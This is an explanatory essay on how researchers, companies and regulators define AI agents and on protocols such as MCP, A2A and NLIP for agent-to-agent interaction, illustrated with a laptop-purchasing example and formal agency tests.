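# Definitions of AI agents and the standardisation of agent-to-agent interaction

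## What are AI agents, and what would a standard for their interaction do?

An AI agent is a system that takes in information from its environment and chooses actions that affect that environment in pursuit of a goal. Researchers, companies and public bodies still disagree about which systems count as agents. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an overview for the French data protection authority, counts robot vacuum cleaners and computer-controlled video game characters among the earlier examples. Most agents that companies now deploy are built around a language model, which has learned from large amounts of text and produces text, including requests to use software. These agents write and run code, file expenses and place orders. Some also deal with agents built by other companies, which requires shared rules for the format, order and meaning of their messages. A set of such rules is called a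 protocol. A protocol or other specification becomes a standard when a formal body adopts it or when many parties use it.

Suppose a company needs 40 laptops. It gives the job to a purchasing agent, which may spend up to 50,000 euros, and the purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent to quote for the laptops and deliver them. The company is the purchasing agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and the supplier is the other agent's principal. The two firms run different software and have never traded with each other. Their interests also differ, so the company has good reason not to reveal that it can pay up to 1,250 euros a laptop.

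### One turn of the loop

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent as a model that directs its own work in a loop. The model makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and revises the plan, repeating until the task is complete or a person has to decide something. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, which would stop a fixed script that had no branch for that rejection. Claude has no record of the cap, so it may ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before it tries again.

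The mechanics underneath are fairly mundane. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation, sets them out as a cycle of requests and replies. For the purchasing agent, one turn would run like this:

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model a body of text. It contains the company's instructions, the conversation so far, and a list of tools with a description of the inputs that each one takes.
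2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that the harness run a function. Here it requests a search of the company's list of approved laptops.
3. The harness runs the search and gets back three approved models.
4. The harness adds this result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again.
5. The model replies with another tool call, perhaps a message to the supplier, or with a final answer that ends the loop.

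As Anthropic puts it, "the model never runs anything on its own". It receives only the tool's description and the result, not the tool's code. If the list of approved laptops is out of date, nothing the model receives will show that.

This division of labour matters for control. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* treats the model as a function that takes in text and returns text, and leaves it to the harness to determine whether an attempted action happens. If the 50,000-euro limit exists only as a sentence in the instructions, the company depends on the model to follow it. If the harness checks the amount in every payment request and refuses anything larger, the limit holds whatever text the model produces. However, the harness does not control every action. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the customer's software usually receives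 notice of the call only after it has finished.

The harness also handles most of an agent's memory. In the cycle above, the model receives the earlier steps only because the harness resends them each time. Anything that should last longer, such as the price this supplier charged last year, has to be stored until the harness loads it. Cloudflare's *Harnesses* lists this among the harness's jobs on each turn, along with building the prompt, handling tool results and deciding whether to continue or stop. Anthropic uses "harness" more narrowly, only for the instructions and guardrails, and counts the environment (where the agent runs and the files and systems it can reach) as a separate component. The wider sense is more useful for identifying which piece of software carried out an action. It also fits Raschka's description of an agent, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, as a system that repeatedly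 calls a model inside an environment.

### Using a tool and dealing with another agent

Within an agent's loop, a search of the company's database can look much like a message to the supplier's agent, because in both cases the agent sends a structured request and receives some text. The difference is that the search goes to a database and the message goes to another agent.

According to the A2A Project's *A2A and MCP*, tools typically have well-defined inputs and outputs, and a single request and response often completes the exchange. Agents plan, keep track of a task over many messages, and behave less predictably. The database returns the same three laptops each time the harness repeats the search, unless someone edits the list. The supplier's agent, unlike a database query, acts for the supplier. It might reply with a question about keyboard layouts, a counter-offer, or an offer of a different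 laptop, and its price might be higher tomorrow.

Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, describe a case similar to the laptop order. A restaurant manager's agent has to buy an ingredient urgently. It reads the restaurant's stock through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an AI application to tools and data. It then contacts suppliers' agents through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent find another and give it a task. A supplier's agent can work on the order over several exchanges and suggest a substitute if the ingredient has run out. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that the agent placing the order cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. In the laptop case, the purchasing agent would receive a delivery date but could not tell from the protocol alone whether the supplier's agent had checked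 the warehouse or made the date up.

Jones and Blount draw the boundary between tools and agents by the kind of interaction, not by the software, and they allow that an agent's skill can appear as a tool if it is simple enough. A supplier could offer its list prices as a tool and leave discounts to an agent, with the same program behind both. All these descriptions come from people who work on or promote A2A, and a tidy division between the two protocols suits them. The underlying distinction still holds, because it depends on whether the other side exercises discretion on behalf of somebody else.

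### What a shared protocol saves

Without a common protocol, engineers have to write custom code for each pair of agents that should work together. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that engineers in supply chain and financial services repeatedly faced this problem and had to start from scratch with every new vendor. The foundation hosts A2A, so it has an interest in promoting it, but the number of pairs is easy to calculate, and connecting each of ten agents to all the others would take 45 separate integrations.

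If each of *n* agents connects directly to the *n* − 1 others, the total is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 integrations, because each integration serves two agents. Twenty agents therefore need 190. If all 20 support one protocol, each needs only one adapter, a piece of code that translates between the agent's own software and the protocol, so the total is 20. Directions on Microsoft (2004) described the same growth in ordinary business software, where three systems need three connections and a fourth brings the total to six. A shared protocol would not reduce the number of connections for three systems, but the benefit grows as more are added. A twenty-first agent, for example, would need 20 new direct integrations but only one adapter.

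The figure of 190 links is an upper bound, reached only if every agent deals with every other. If the 20 agents are ten buyers and ten suppliers, and every link is between a buyer and a supplier, the number falls to 100. The figure of 20 adapters is optimistic because it holds only if there is one protocol. If two are in use and every agent has to support both, the number doubles to 40.

A further assumption is that an adapter replaces everything the custom code did, but an adapter handles only what the protocol covers. Two engineers connecting one buyer to one supplier can agree by phone whether prices include tax. With an adapter, that question stays open unless the protocol specifies the answer.

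### Four levels of agreement

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards on information technology. One of them, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Cloud computing — Interoperability and portability* (2017), defines interoperability as the ability of systems to exchange information and to make mutual use of it. Mutual use is the more demanding requirement. The document distinguishes five kinds of interoperability, and ISO/IEC's *Internet of things (IoT) — Interoperability for IoT systems — Part 1* (2019) applies the same five to connected devices. ISO and IEC did not write either document for AI agents, but the distinctions apply well to them. The last two kinds are behavioural interoperability, which concerns results, and policy interoperability, which concerns compliance with law and organisational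 rules. Both relate to how the parties must behave, so they can be combined, leaving four levels.

| What the parties agree on | ISO/IEC's term | In the laptop order |
|---|---|---|
| How messages travel | Transport | Both agents use HTTPS, the web's encrypted connection |
| What format messages have | Syntactic | A quote has fields for item, quantity and unit price |
| What messages mean | Semantic | The unit price is in euros and excludes value added tax |
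| How the parties must behave | Behavioural and policy | The supplier holds a quote for ten days and sends no substitute without approval |

Agreement on the first two levels does not guarantee agreement on the other two. Suppose the supplier's agent quotes a unit price of 1,200 euros, so that forty laptops come to 48,000 euros, which is within the limit. If that price excludes value added tax at 20 per cent and the purchasing agent treats it as final, the bill will be 57,600 euros. An automatic format check would not catch the mistake, because the message arrived intact and every field had the right format. Even if both agents interpreted the price in the same way, the supplier's agent could withdraw the quote an hour later unless a rule about conduct prevented it.

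Existing protocols support message delivery better than they support mutual understanding between agents. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 protocols on nine features and rates support for each feature as explicit, partial or absent. Thirteen explicitly support transport. Far fewer support clarifying a request, aligning context or verifying a result, and the survey names A2A and two lesser-known protocols, Agora and PXP, as examples of the few that do so fairly explicitly. It gives the example of the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield", which would lead a human travel agent to ask which Springfield. Most of the protocols deliver and parse the instruction correctly but have no step for asking. *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes a new protocol, likewise finds that existing designs overwhelmingly concentrate on how agents find each other, exchange messages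 and invoke tools.

The survey's marks are judgements based mainly on published specifications, and none come from tests of running systems. A2A's good mark for clarification should be interpreted carefully. A2A allows a task to pause while the remote agent waits for more input, so the agent can ask a question, but this helps only if one of the agents detects that there is something to ask. In the tax example neither does, and the order goes through.

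The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) is built on the expectation that language models can close the gap by themselves, since they cope well with loosely worded text. Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues (2026), in *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents*, argue that rigid message structures break when one side changes its internal data. An NLIP message therefore has only three required fields: the content, its format (text, for instance) and a subformat (English). A model at each end translates the content into whatever form the local system uses, so the buyer and the supplier could keep quite different databases and still trade. Xing and colleagues warn of "semantic drift", the loss of context or misreading of specialised terms between systems, and recommend labels, references to shared vocabularies and local validation rules as safeguards. These safeguards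 are agreements about meaning, so agents using NLIP still need such agreements. A good model would very likely interpret "1,200 euros excluding tax" correctly, but it has no reliable way to recover the words "excluding tax" if the sender left them out.

Rules of conduct tend to be specific to a trade. Jones and Blount accept that a general model of tasks cannot define every rule for commerce or financial services, and A2A leaves such rules to extensions, which are optional additions that an agent declares in advance. If an agent marks an extension as required, both sides must support it before the interaction proceeds. So the third and fourth levels can be standardised, though probably one field at a time. Until that happens, developers have to do the work themselves, which brings back some of the 190 integrations. Yuan and colleagues observe that developers put the missing mechanisms back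 through prompts, wrappers and task-specific adapters.

### Formal standards and standards through use

A specification can become a standard by two routes. Electronic Design's *What's The Difference Between De Jure And De Facto Standards?* describes de jure standards as those a formal organisation ratifies through its official procedures, and de facto standards as those an industry and its customers adopt widely. The formal route aims at consensus. At ISO and IEC, national committees take part in the technical work and vote on the text. The published standard is still only a recommendation, and ISO and IEC leave it to independent certification bodies to assess whether a product conforms. A law or contract can make a formal standard binding.

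NLIP went through a formal standards body. A working group in an open consortium of companies and universities began in June 2024 and had a first version by October. The work then moved to Ecma International, which standardises the JavaScript programming language and published the protocol as ECMA-430 in December 2025. Xing and colleagues report that the open group met weekly to build prototypes, while the Ecma committee, which admits only member organisations, met monthly to settle the text.

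A2A spread without such a vote. Google launched it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open-source projects. IBM merged a competing protocol into it that August, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, took over the project in August 2026 and says more than 150 organisations support it. MCP began at Anthropic and now belongs to the same foundation. Darous calls MCP the dominant standard across most uses of agentic AI, a loose term that often means several agents working together.

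The de jure and de facto routes overlap. *Why Standardization Efforts Fail* counts industry consortia's specifications as standards, along with those of formal bodies and proprietary ones that win through use. A2A and MCP now belong to the consortium group, since a foundation governs them and no national committee has voted on them. ISO and IEC can also put a specification that is already in wide use through their own approval process.

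Neither a formal standard number nor a list of supporters shows how much agents use a protocol. A2A has the backing of 150 organisations, but that count does not show how many tasks their agents exchange. For NLIP, Xing and colleagues point to AG2, a toolkit for building agents that was downloaded more than a million times in March 2026. AG2 did not add support for NLIP until April, so those downloads do not measure use of the protocol.

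## How do researchers, companies and public bodies define an AI agent?

Most definitions of an AI agent start with a system that takes in information and acts on its environment to reach a goal, then add conditions. Without those conditions, the description could fit almost anything from a thermostat to a self-driving car. The definitions differ in which conditions they add, and therefore in which systems they exclude.

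### Definitions from the 1990s

*Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), a textbook that 200 colleges and universities used that year, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. An effector is whatever carries out an action, such as a robot's arm or a software command that changes a file. The definition doesn't require goals, learning or independence. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) shows that every program is an agent under this definition if the environment is whatever supplies the program's input and receives its output, because taking input then counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting.

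This may not have troubled Russell and Norvig much, because they meant the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. An engineer can treat a thermostat as an agent when that helps with the design. The difficulty comes when someone, such as a regulator, needs to separate agents from other systems.

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. On the weak notion, which they thought fairly uncontroversial, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

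- **Autonomy:** it operates without direct intervention by people and has some control over its own actions and internal state.
- **Social ability:** it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of agent communication language.
- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
- **Pro-activeness:** it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal and does not only respond to events.

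Social ability differs from the other requirements because a program that works entirely alone lacks it, however capable the program is. Few later definitions kept it.

People who use the stronger notion also describe or build agents with concepts that normally apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings test this idea on an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. He describes a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is coherent but useless, since everyone has a simpler mechanical explanation of the switch. For a very complex system, the mechanical explanation may be too long to help, and talk of beliefs and goals becomes a convenient shorthand. Whether something is an agent in this sense therefore depends partly on how well the observer understands it.

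The same paper lists attributes that some researchers added, including veracity (the agent does not knowingly communicate false information) and benevolence (agents have no conflicting goals, so each always tries to do what others ask). Neither is a safe assumption for the laptop order, where the supplier gains from every euro the buyer overpays.

Franklin and Graesser compared about ten definitions and noticed that the word "agent" ordinarily means either one who acts or one who acts in place of another with permission. Anyone who acts for another also acts, so they set out to define the broader meaning. By their definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it "over time, in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it senses later. A designer can build in this agenda.

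A payroll program fails this test because its output does not normally affect what it reads next, and it stops after each run until someone starts it again. A spell checker that processes a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as the author types might pass. A thermostat passes, although it senses only one thing and has only one action. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result as a risk of any definition, and conceded that their class was too large to be very useful without further properties, such as learning or the ability to move between machines.

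They set aside the meaning of "agent" as someone who acts for another with permission. That meaning is the one that matters once an AI agent can spend somebody's money, because people then need to know what it has authority to do, a question that doesn't arise with a thermostat.

### Definitions for systems built on language models

More recent definitions focus on who decides what the system does next. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI characterised agentic systems by their ability to take actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, "without their behavior having been specified in advance". That condition excludes the thermostat, because its maker fixed every response. It also excludes most conventional scripts, without mentioning language models. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) includes this definition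 among seven influential ones.

Anthropic's 2024 definition describes agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic contrasts them with workflows, in which developers fix the path in advance and models only carry out steps along it. Willison welcomed the clarity of this definition in *Building effective agents*. His main complaint is that most people who talk about agents assume that everyone shares their definition.

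Definitions of an AI agent differ, even among companies that sell the same sort of software. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, defines an agent as a system that uses a language model "to decide the control flow of an application". Suppose a script sends each incoming invoice to a model, which labels it routine or doubtful. The script then pays the routine invoices and forwards the doubtful ones to a member of staff. The model chooses the branch, so LangChain's definition plausibly covers the system. Under Anthropic's definition, the system is a workflow rather than an agent, because developers wrote both branches and the model cannot add another. Darous reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, sets its first level of agentic AI at this point, where a model's output can direct a workflow.

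### A threshold or a set of scales

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, combines a threshold with a set of scales. To count as an agent at all, a system has to meet three requirements:

1. It has a measurable effect on its environment, and its actions alter that environment in a meaningful and lasting way.
2. It pursues goals through planning in several steps, and adapts those goals to circumstances.
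3. It keeps an up-to-date representation of its environment, which lasts from one interaction to the next.

A basic chatbot does not meet Bent's definition of an agent, because it turns input into output and changes nothing else. A program that only sorts images into categories does not meet it either. Bent grades systems that do meet the definition as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner is at the threshold level for interaction and goals, and at the intermediate level for autonomy and coherence. Its coherence rating reflects the fact that it stores maps and its cleaning history. A personal assistant that books travel and remembers its user's preferences reaches the intermediate level on everything except learning.

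The worked cases do not fit the requirements perfectly. The vacuum cleaner has a single cleaning objective, although the second requirement is that goals be adaptive rather than fixed. Expert systems, which apply hand-written rules, fail partly because they cannot learn, but learning is not one of the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner cannot improve with experience either. Bent says that whether a language model with tools qualifies, probably the most common case today, depends on the implementation. Bent offers the gradings as illustrations and calls for quantitative measures. Without such measures, two careful assessors could easily reach different verdicts on the same product.

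Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put more weight on degrees. They still require an agent to have some goal and some influence on its environment, but most of their framework consists of four scales from 0 to 5:

- **Autonomy** runs from a system that can act only as its principal dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. They adapted the scale from the levels used for self-driving cars.
- **Efficacy** measures how much the system can affect the world.
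- **Goal complexity** runs from no goal, through a single goal pursued directly, to a system that generates goals of its own.
- **Generality** runs from no task at all, through one specific task, to the whole range of human cognitive work.

Efficacy depends on the system's impact within its environment, which can be constrained, intermediate or comprehensive, and on whether that environment is simulated, mediated or physical. A simulated environment is a closed virtual space. In a mediated environment the system affects the world only through people, and in a physical one it handles real objects directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set out the scores in a grid. If the impact levels are numbered *i* = 1 to 3 and the environments *j* = 1 to 3, each in the order given, the efficacy score is *i* + *j* − 1. A system that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program,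 has constrained impact in a simulated environment and scores 1 (1 + 1 − 1). A Waymo self-driving car has intermediate impact in a physical environment and scores 4 (2 + 3 − 1).

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

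These profiles do not produce a single ranking. The Waymo car is the most autonomous of the four and can do the most damage, yet it is less general than a chatbot that cannot act on anything by itself. AlphaGo has the same autonomy score as Claude with tools, although it acts only on a simulated board. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that oversight should therefore match the profile. For instance, highly autonomous systems may need continuous monitoring, while systems with complex goals are harder to test. A profile also describes a particular deployment. If the company in the laptop example adds a payment tool to a model that could previously only search, the system's efficacy rises even though the model is unchanged.

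The efficacy scale has a gap that matters for commerce. An agent that orders from a supplier's agent and pays through the bank's software handles no physical object and doesn't wait for a person to act on its advice, so its environment is not physical, mediated or simulated. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel face this problem when rating Claude, which they describe as working mainly through people but able to act more directly through other software. They give it a 3 and accept that the weightings may need adjustment.

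### Official definitions

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, contains no legal definition of an agent. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate category because the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model already cover them. The rules for those two categories apply to agents as well:

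- The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities apply, and may require safeguards in an agent's design.
- From 2 August 2026, transparency rules apply to agents intended to interact with people or to generate content.
- Agents that qualify as high-risk systems face further requirements, some from 2 December 2027 and others from 2 August 2028.
- A model's autonomy and use of tools can help decide whether it counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider.

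An agent's legal treatment in the EU depends on its purpose and the model it uses, and a company cannot avoid the AI Act by calling its product something else. The European Commission's working description says an agent must be able to process input from its environment and take actions that may affect that environment. The Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as preliminary.

The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) compares existing definitions with the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD is an intergovernmental body whose AI definitions influence many national policies. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* reports that all 18 sources in the comparison mention objectives and outputs, but only four mention data or input. The OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, distinguishes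 "AI agents" from "agentic AI", terms that companies often use interchangeably. AI agents perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to achieve specific goals. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a task and pursue complex objectives over long periods with little supervision. Inria (2026), the French computer science institute, also finds orchestrated collaboration between agents in the definitions of agentic AI it reviews.

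The laptop order does not fit this pair of terms well. It involves two agents and several exchanges, but nobody coordinates the agents, and they negotiate for different prices. "Agentic AI" in the OECD's sense suits a team inside one organisation better than a buyer and a seller.

Other public bodies define agents differently. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), as quoted by Darous, defines an AI agent as an AI system that "uses language models to achieve objectives". This excludes robot vacuum cleaners, AlphaGo and most of the agents that researchers built in the 1990s. The British data protection regulator (ICO) defines agents broadly and mentions language models and other foundation models only in its definition of agentic AI. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, emphasises that an agent acts on behalf of users, which is the meaning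 that Franklin and Graesser set aside.

Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, call it the only formal framework devoted to the subject. The framework states that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent" and lists common features, chiefly that an agent plans and acts with some independence over multiple steps towards a goal the user sets. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that the technology is outpacing legal frameworks and evaluates the technical accuracy of definitions in governance documents, including Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework and the ICO's guidance on agentic AI.

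### Four systems under five definitions

Four example systems make the practical differences easier to see. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room is too cold. A plain chatbot answers messages and has no tools. In a fixed workflow, a script passes each incoming invoice to a language model, which copies out the total, and the script records it in the accounts. Unlike in the earlier invoice example, the model does not choose a branch. A coding agent receives a bug report, reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again until they pass.

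| Definition | Thermostat | Plain chatbot | Fixed workflow | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | No: idle between messages | No: its output does not affect its next input | Yes |
| Spanish authority (AEPD) | No: no language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No: no language model | No: no tools to direct | No: the script fixes the path | Yes |
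| Bent | No: no planning | No: no lasting effect | No: no planning | Yes, if it keeps track of its environment between interactions |

Franklin and Graesser accepted the thermostat, and Bent explicitly excludes basic chatbots. Most of the other answers apply a definition's wording to a case its authors did not discuss, and some are debatable. A chatbot passes one of Franklin and Graesser's tests because its reply clearly influences what the user types next. It fails their definition only because it stops after each answer, much as the payroll program does. The two generous answers in the AEPD's row rest on one sentence of a 71-page guide. The phrase "achieve objectives" in that sentence could cover answering a question or copying out a total.

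All five definitions include the coding agent and differ only on the simpler systems. Anthropic's and Bent's definitions have the same result in every column, but for different reasons. They differ on the robot vacuum cleaner, which Bent counts as an agent, whereas Anthropic's definition requires a language model. Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion would also include only the coding agent, if exchanging messages with a user counts as social ability.

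### Levels of autonomy

Almost everyone regards autonomy as a matter of degree, so several groups have divided it into levels. The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale, taken from earlier work by Feng, that describes the role left to the user. The user is an operator who directs the work at level 1, a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4 and only an observer at level 5.

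The OECD paper has four levels, which PPC Land sets out. They concern a single action:

- **No-action autonomy:** the system recommends, and a person decides whether to act.
- **Low-action autonomy:** the system proposes an action and proceeds only if a person approves.
- **Medium-action autonomy:** the system acts unless a person steps in to stop it.
- **High-action autonomy:** the system acts without human involvement.

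Suppose the purchasing agent picks the laptops, negotiates the price and fills in the order, then waits for a manager to approve it. On the OECD's scale this is low-action autonomy, the second-lowest level. On Feng's scale the manager is an approver, which puts the agent at level 4 out of 5. Both are accurate, because the OECD's level describes the final step and Feng's describes the manager's part in the whole job.

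Converting between scales can give a different level from applying a scale directly. The purchasing agent fits level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale well, because it does most of the work but relies on its principal for critical decisions. Staufer and colleagues equate that level with level 2 on Feng's scale, but applying Feng's scale directly would put the agent at level 4. A contract that limits suppliers to "level 3 agents" would be unclear unless it named the scale.

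### How the AI Agent Index chose its 30 systems

Staufer and colleagues had to turn these ideas into tests that people could apply to real products. They decline to offer a new definition of an agent. Their index documents 30 widely used systems, which they selected from 95 candidates as of 31 December 2025. Searches with language models produced the candidates, and the team checked the list against other catalogues and consulted two experts on Chinese products. Every system in the index had to pass four tests of agency:

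- **Autonomy:** at least level 2 on Feng's scale, where user and agent plan and carry out the work together.
- **Goal complexity:** the system can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself, starting from a high-level task without step-by-step instructions.
- **Environmental interaction:** it has write access, meaning that it can change things on a computer and not just read them, and it can choose its tools.
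- **Generality:** it copes with incomplete instructions and adapts to new tasks.

It also had to meet at least one of three criteria for impact: the product had attracted enough public interest (10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), its developer was worth at least a billion dollars, or its developer belonged to one of several groups of leading AI companies or had signed certain safety commitments. Finally, the product had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills, and general-purpose in practice. The last condition excluded GitHub Copilot as a coding-only tool. Claude Code, which Anthropic also advertises for coding, was included because it can do general tasks by writing code.

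The selection contains 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that operate a web browser or a device, and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. The team recorded 45 pieces of information about each one, 1,350 in all, from public documents and correspondence with developers. They did not run experiments on the agents' behaviour. When they invited developers to correct the entries, 23 per cent responded in some form and only four out of 30 gave substantive comments.

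Autonomy ratings vary by type of product. Chat assistants are generally rated at levels 1 to 3, since many of them act and then wait for the next message. Browser agents reach levels 4 and 5, and two of the five give the user no way to take part once the agent has started. A business platform can have different ratings for building an agent and for using it. People do most of the work while they design the agent (levels 1 and 2), but once it is running, a new email or a change in a database can trigger it without anyone present (levels 3 to 5).

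Outsiders can check these tests, for example by counting tool calls, but the threshold of three is a convention. The purchasing agent would barely reach it with a search, a request for a quote and an order. It also has write access, but the index would exclude it because it is an internal system that the public cannot use and because it only buys things. Neither reason affects whether it is an agent. The index's statistics describe prominent general-purpose products, which may include the platform on which the company built its purchasing agent but not the agent itself.

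### Does the disagreement matter?

Wooldridge and Jennings wrote that if many people are building interesting and useful applications, it hardly matters that they disagree about details of terminology. But they warned that without discussion, "agent" could become a "noise" term that people misuse and that confuses researchers. Thirty years later, Bent argues that this has happened and that it harms both evaluation and policy.

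The case is stronger for evaluation. Bent points to two papers from the same AI conference with agents in their titles. In one, the agents are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. In the other, they learn by trial and error to play hide and seek and find treasure. A reader would learn almost nothing about one kind from a benchmark for the other. Bent also finds that several recent benchmarks test supposed components of agency without defining an agent. Surveys have a similar problem. Raji and Bashir cite figures from the consultancy KPMG in which the share of organisations deploying agents rose from about 11 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 to 42 per cent in the third. Without knowing whether chatbots or fixed workflows counted as agents, a reader cannot tell how much of that rise reflects new technology rather than new labels.

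Bent's argument about policy is mostly a forecast. The evidence is that an advocacy group published definitions of two "dimensions" of agency, one borrowed from OpenAI, and a policy article then cited them. One of that article's two authors had also written the group's definitions. This shows that a definition entered policy debate, but not that it caused a law to go wrong. Raji and Bashir repeat the concern that a poor definition may mislead policymakers, but they take it from Bent, so it is not independent support. The AI Act is something of a counterexample, because it applies to agents without defining them. A definition matters more in guidance like the Spanish authority's or a framework like Singapore's, where the word "agent" helps set the document's scope.

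The label matters even less when two systems exchange messages. The purchasing agent has no access to the supplier's internal workings, and a fixed script that returned valid quotes would serve it as well as a language model. The buyer needs to know whether the other side has the authority to make a binding offer, and none of the five definitions in the table addresses that.

The same holds for rules inside a company. Suppose the buyer forbids AI agents to place orders without a manager's approval. The rule would apply to its purchasing agent under all five definitions. Under Anthropic's definition or Bent's, it would not apply to a fixed script that reorders laptops whenever stock runs low and uses a language model only to read the supplier's price list. That script could spend the same 50,000 euros. A rule for any software that can commit the company's money would cover both, and nobody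 would have to decide which of them was an agent.

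## Can a formal test tell whether a system is an agent?

Verbal definitions of an agent leave room for judgement, and a thermostat is an agent under some of them but not others. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards, have tried to replace that judgement with mathematics.

They usually start with the policy. At each step a system receives an observation and takes an action. Its history, *h*, is everything it has observed and done so far. A policy assigns a probability π(*a* | *h*) to each available action *a*, and for any history these probabilities add up to 1. After three quotes for laptops, for example, the purchasing agent's policy might give a probability of 0.7 to accepting the cheapest, 0.2 to asking for a discount and 0.1 to waiting. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*,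 define an agent as any function of this kind, provided that at least two actions and two observations are possible.

A policy is a useful notation for what a system does, but this definition doesn't separate agents from anything else. A thermostat fits it, because its policy switches the heating on with probability 1 if the last reading is below the setting. A rock fits too, with a policy that gives "stay put" a probability of 1 after every history. The environment also fits, because it takes in the agent's actions and returns observations, so swapping the two labels turns any environment into an agent.

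### Comparing two explanations of the same behaviour

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) adds a way to separate the two. It starts from the contrast that Shoham's light switch illustrated. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version, a system can be explained mechanically or through beliefs and goals. The mechanical explanation works better for a falling stone, and "it wants to win" works better for a network that plays Go well. The thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

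In their formal version, a device is a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An agent is a goal together with the policy that pursues it, allowing for some mistakes. The observer lists possible devices, gives each a weight, and calculates the weighted average of the probabilities that they assign to the observed behaviour. Call the result *M*_d, and call the equivalent figure for agents *M*_g. If the observer starts out thinking that a device and an agent are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

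P(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d)

Suppose a marker on a grid moves right ten times in a row. If it chose among four directions at random, the probability of this sequence would be (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Two other explanations do much better:

- **Agent:** the marker is heading for one of 16 equally likely goals and makes the best move 90 per cent of the time. Only one goal is in the right place, so the probability is 0.9¹⁰/16, about 0.022.
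- **Device:** the marker has one of four equally likely directions built in and keeps to it 90 per cent of the time. The probability is 0.9¹⁰/4, about 0.087.

The calculation ignores the other goals and directions because they add so little. The odds are four to one in favour of the device, so the probability that the marker is an agent is 0.2. Both explanations predict each move equally well, and the odds favour the device only because there were fewer directions than goals to choose from. If five of the 16 goals lay further along the same row, the odds would be five to four in favour of the agent.

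Now a barrier crosses the row, and walls leave only one shortest way round it. The marker makes four moves right, one up, two right, one down and four right. All twelve are the best moves for a goal-seeker, so the agent's score is 0.9¹²/16, about 0.018. For a device that keeps going right, the moves up and down are errors. Each of the three wrong directions has a probability of 0.1/3, or 1/30, so the device's score falls to 0.9¹⁰ × (1/30)²/4, about 0.0001. The agent's score is now about 180 times the device's.

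An observer could instead give the device a richer rule, such as "go right, go up at a barrier, and come back down once past it", which fits all twelve moves as well as the goal does. If the observer's list contains eight equally likely rules of this sort, the device scores 0.9¹²/8 and is favoured by two to one. If the list contains 32, the goal is favoured by two to one, even though the marker's moves are the same.

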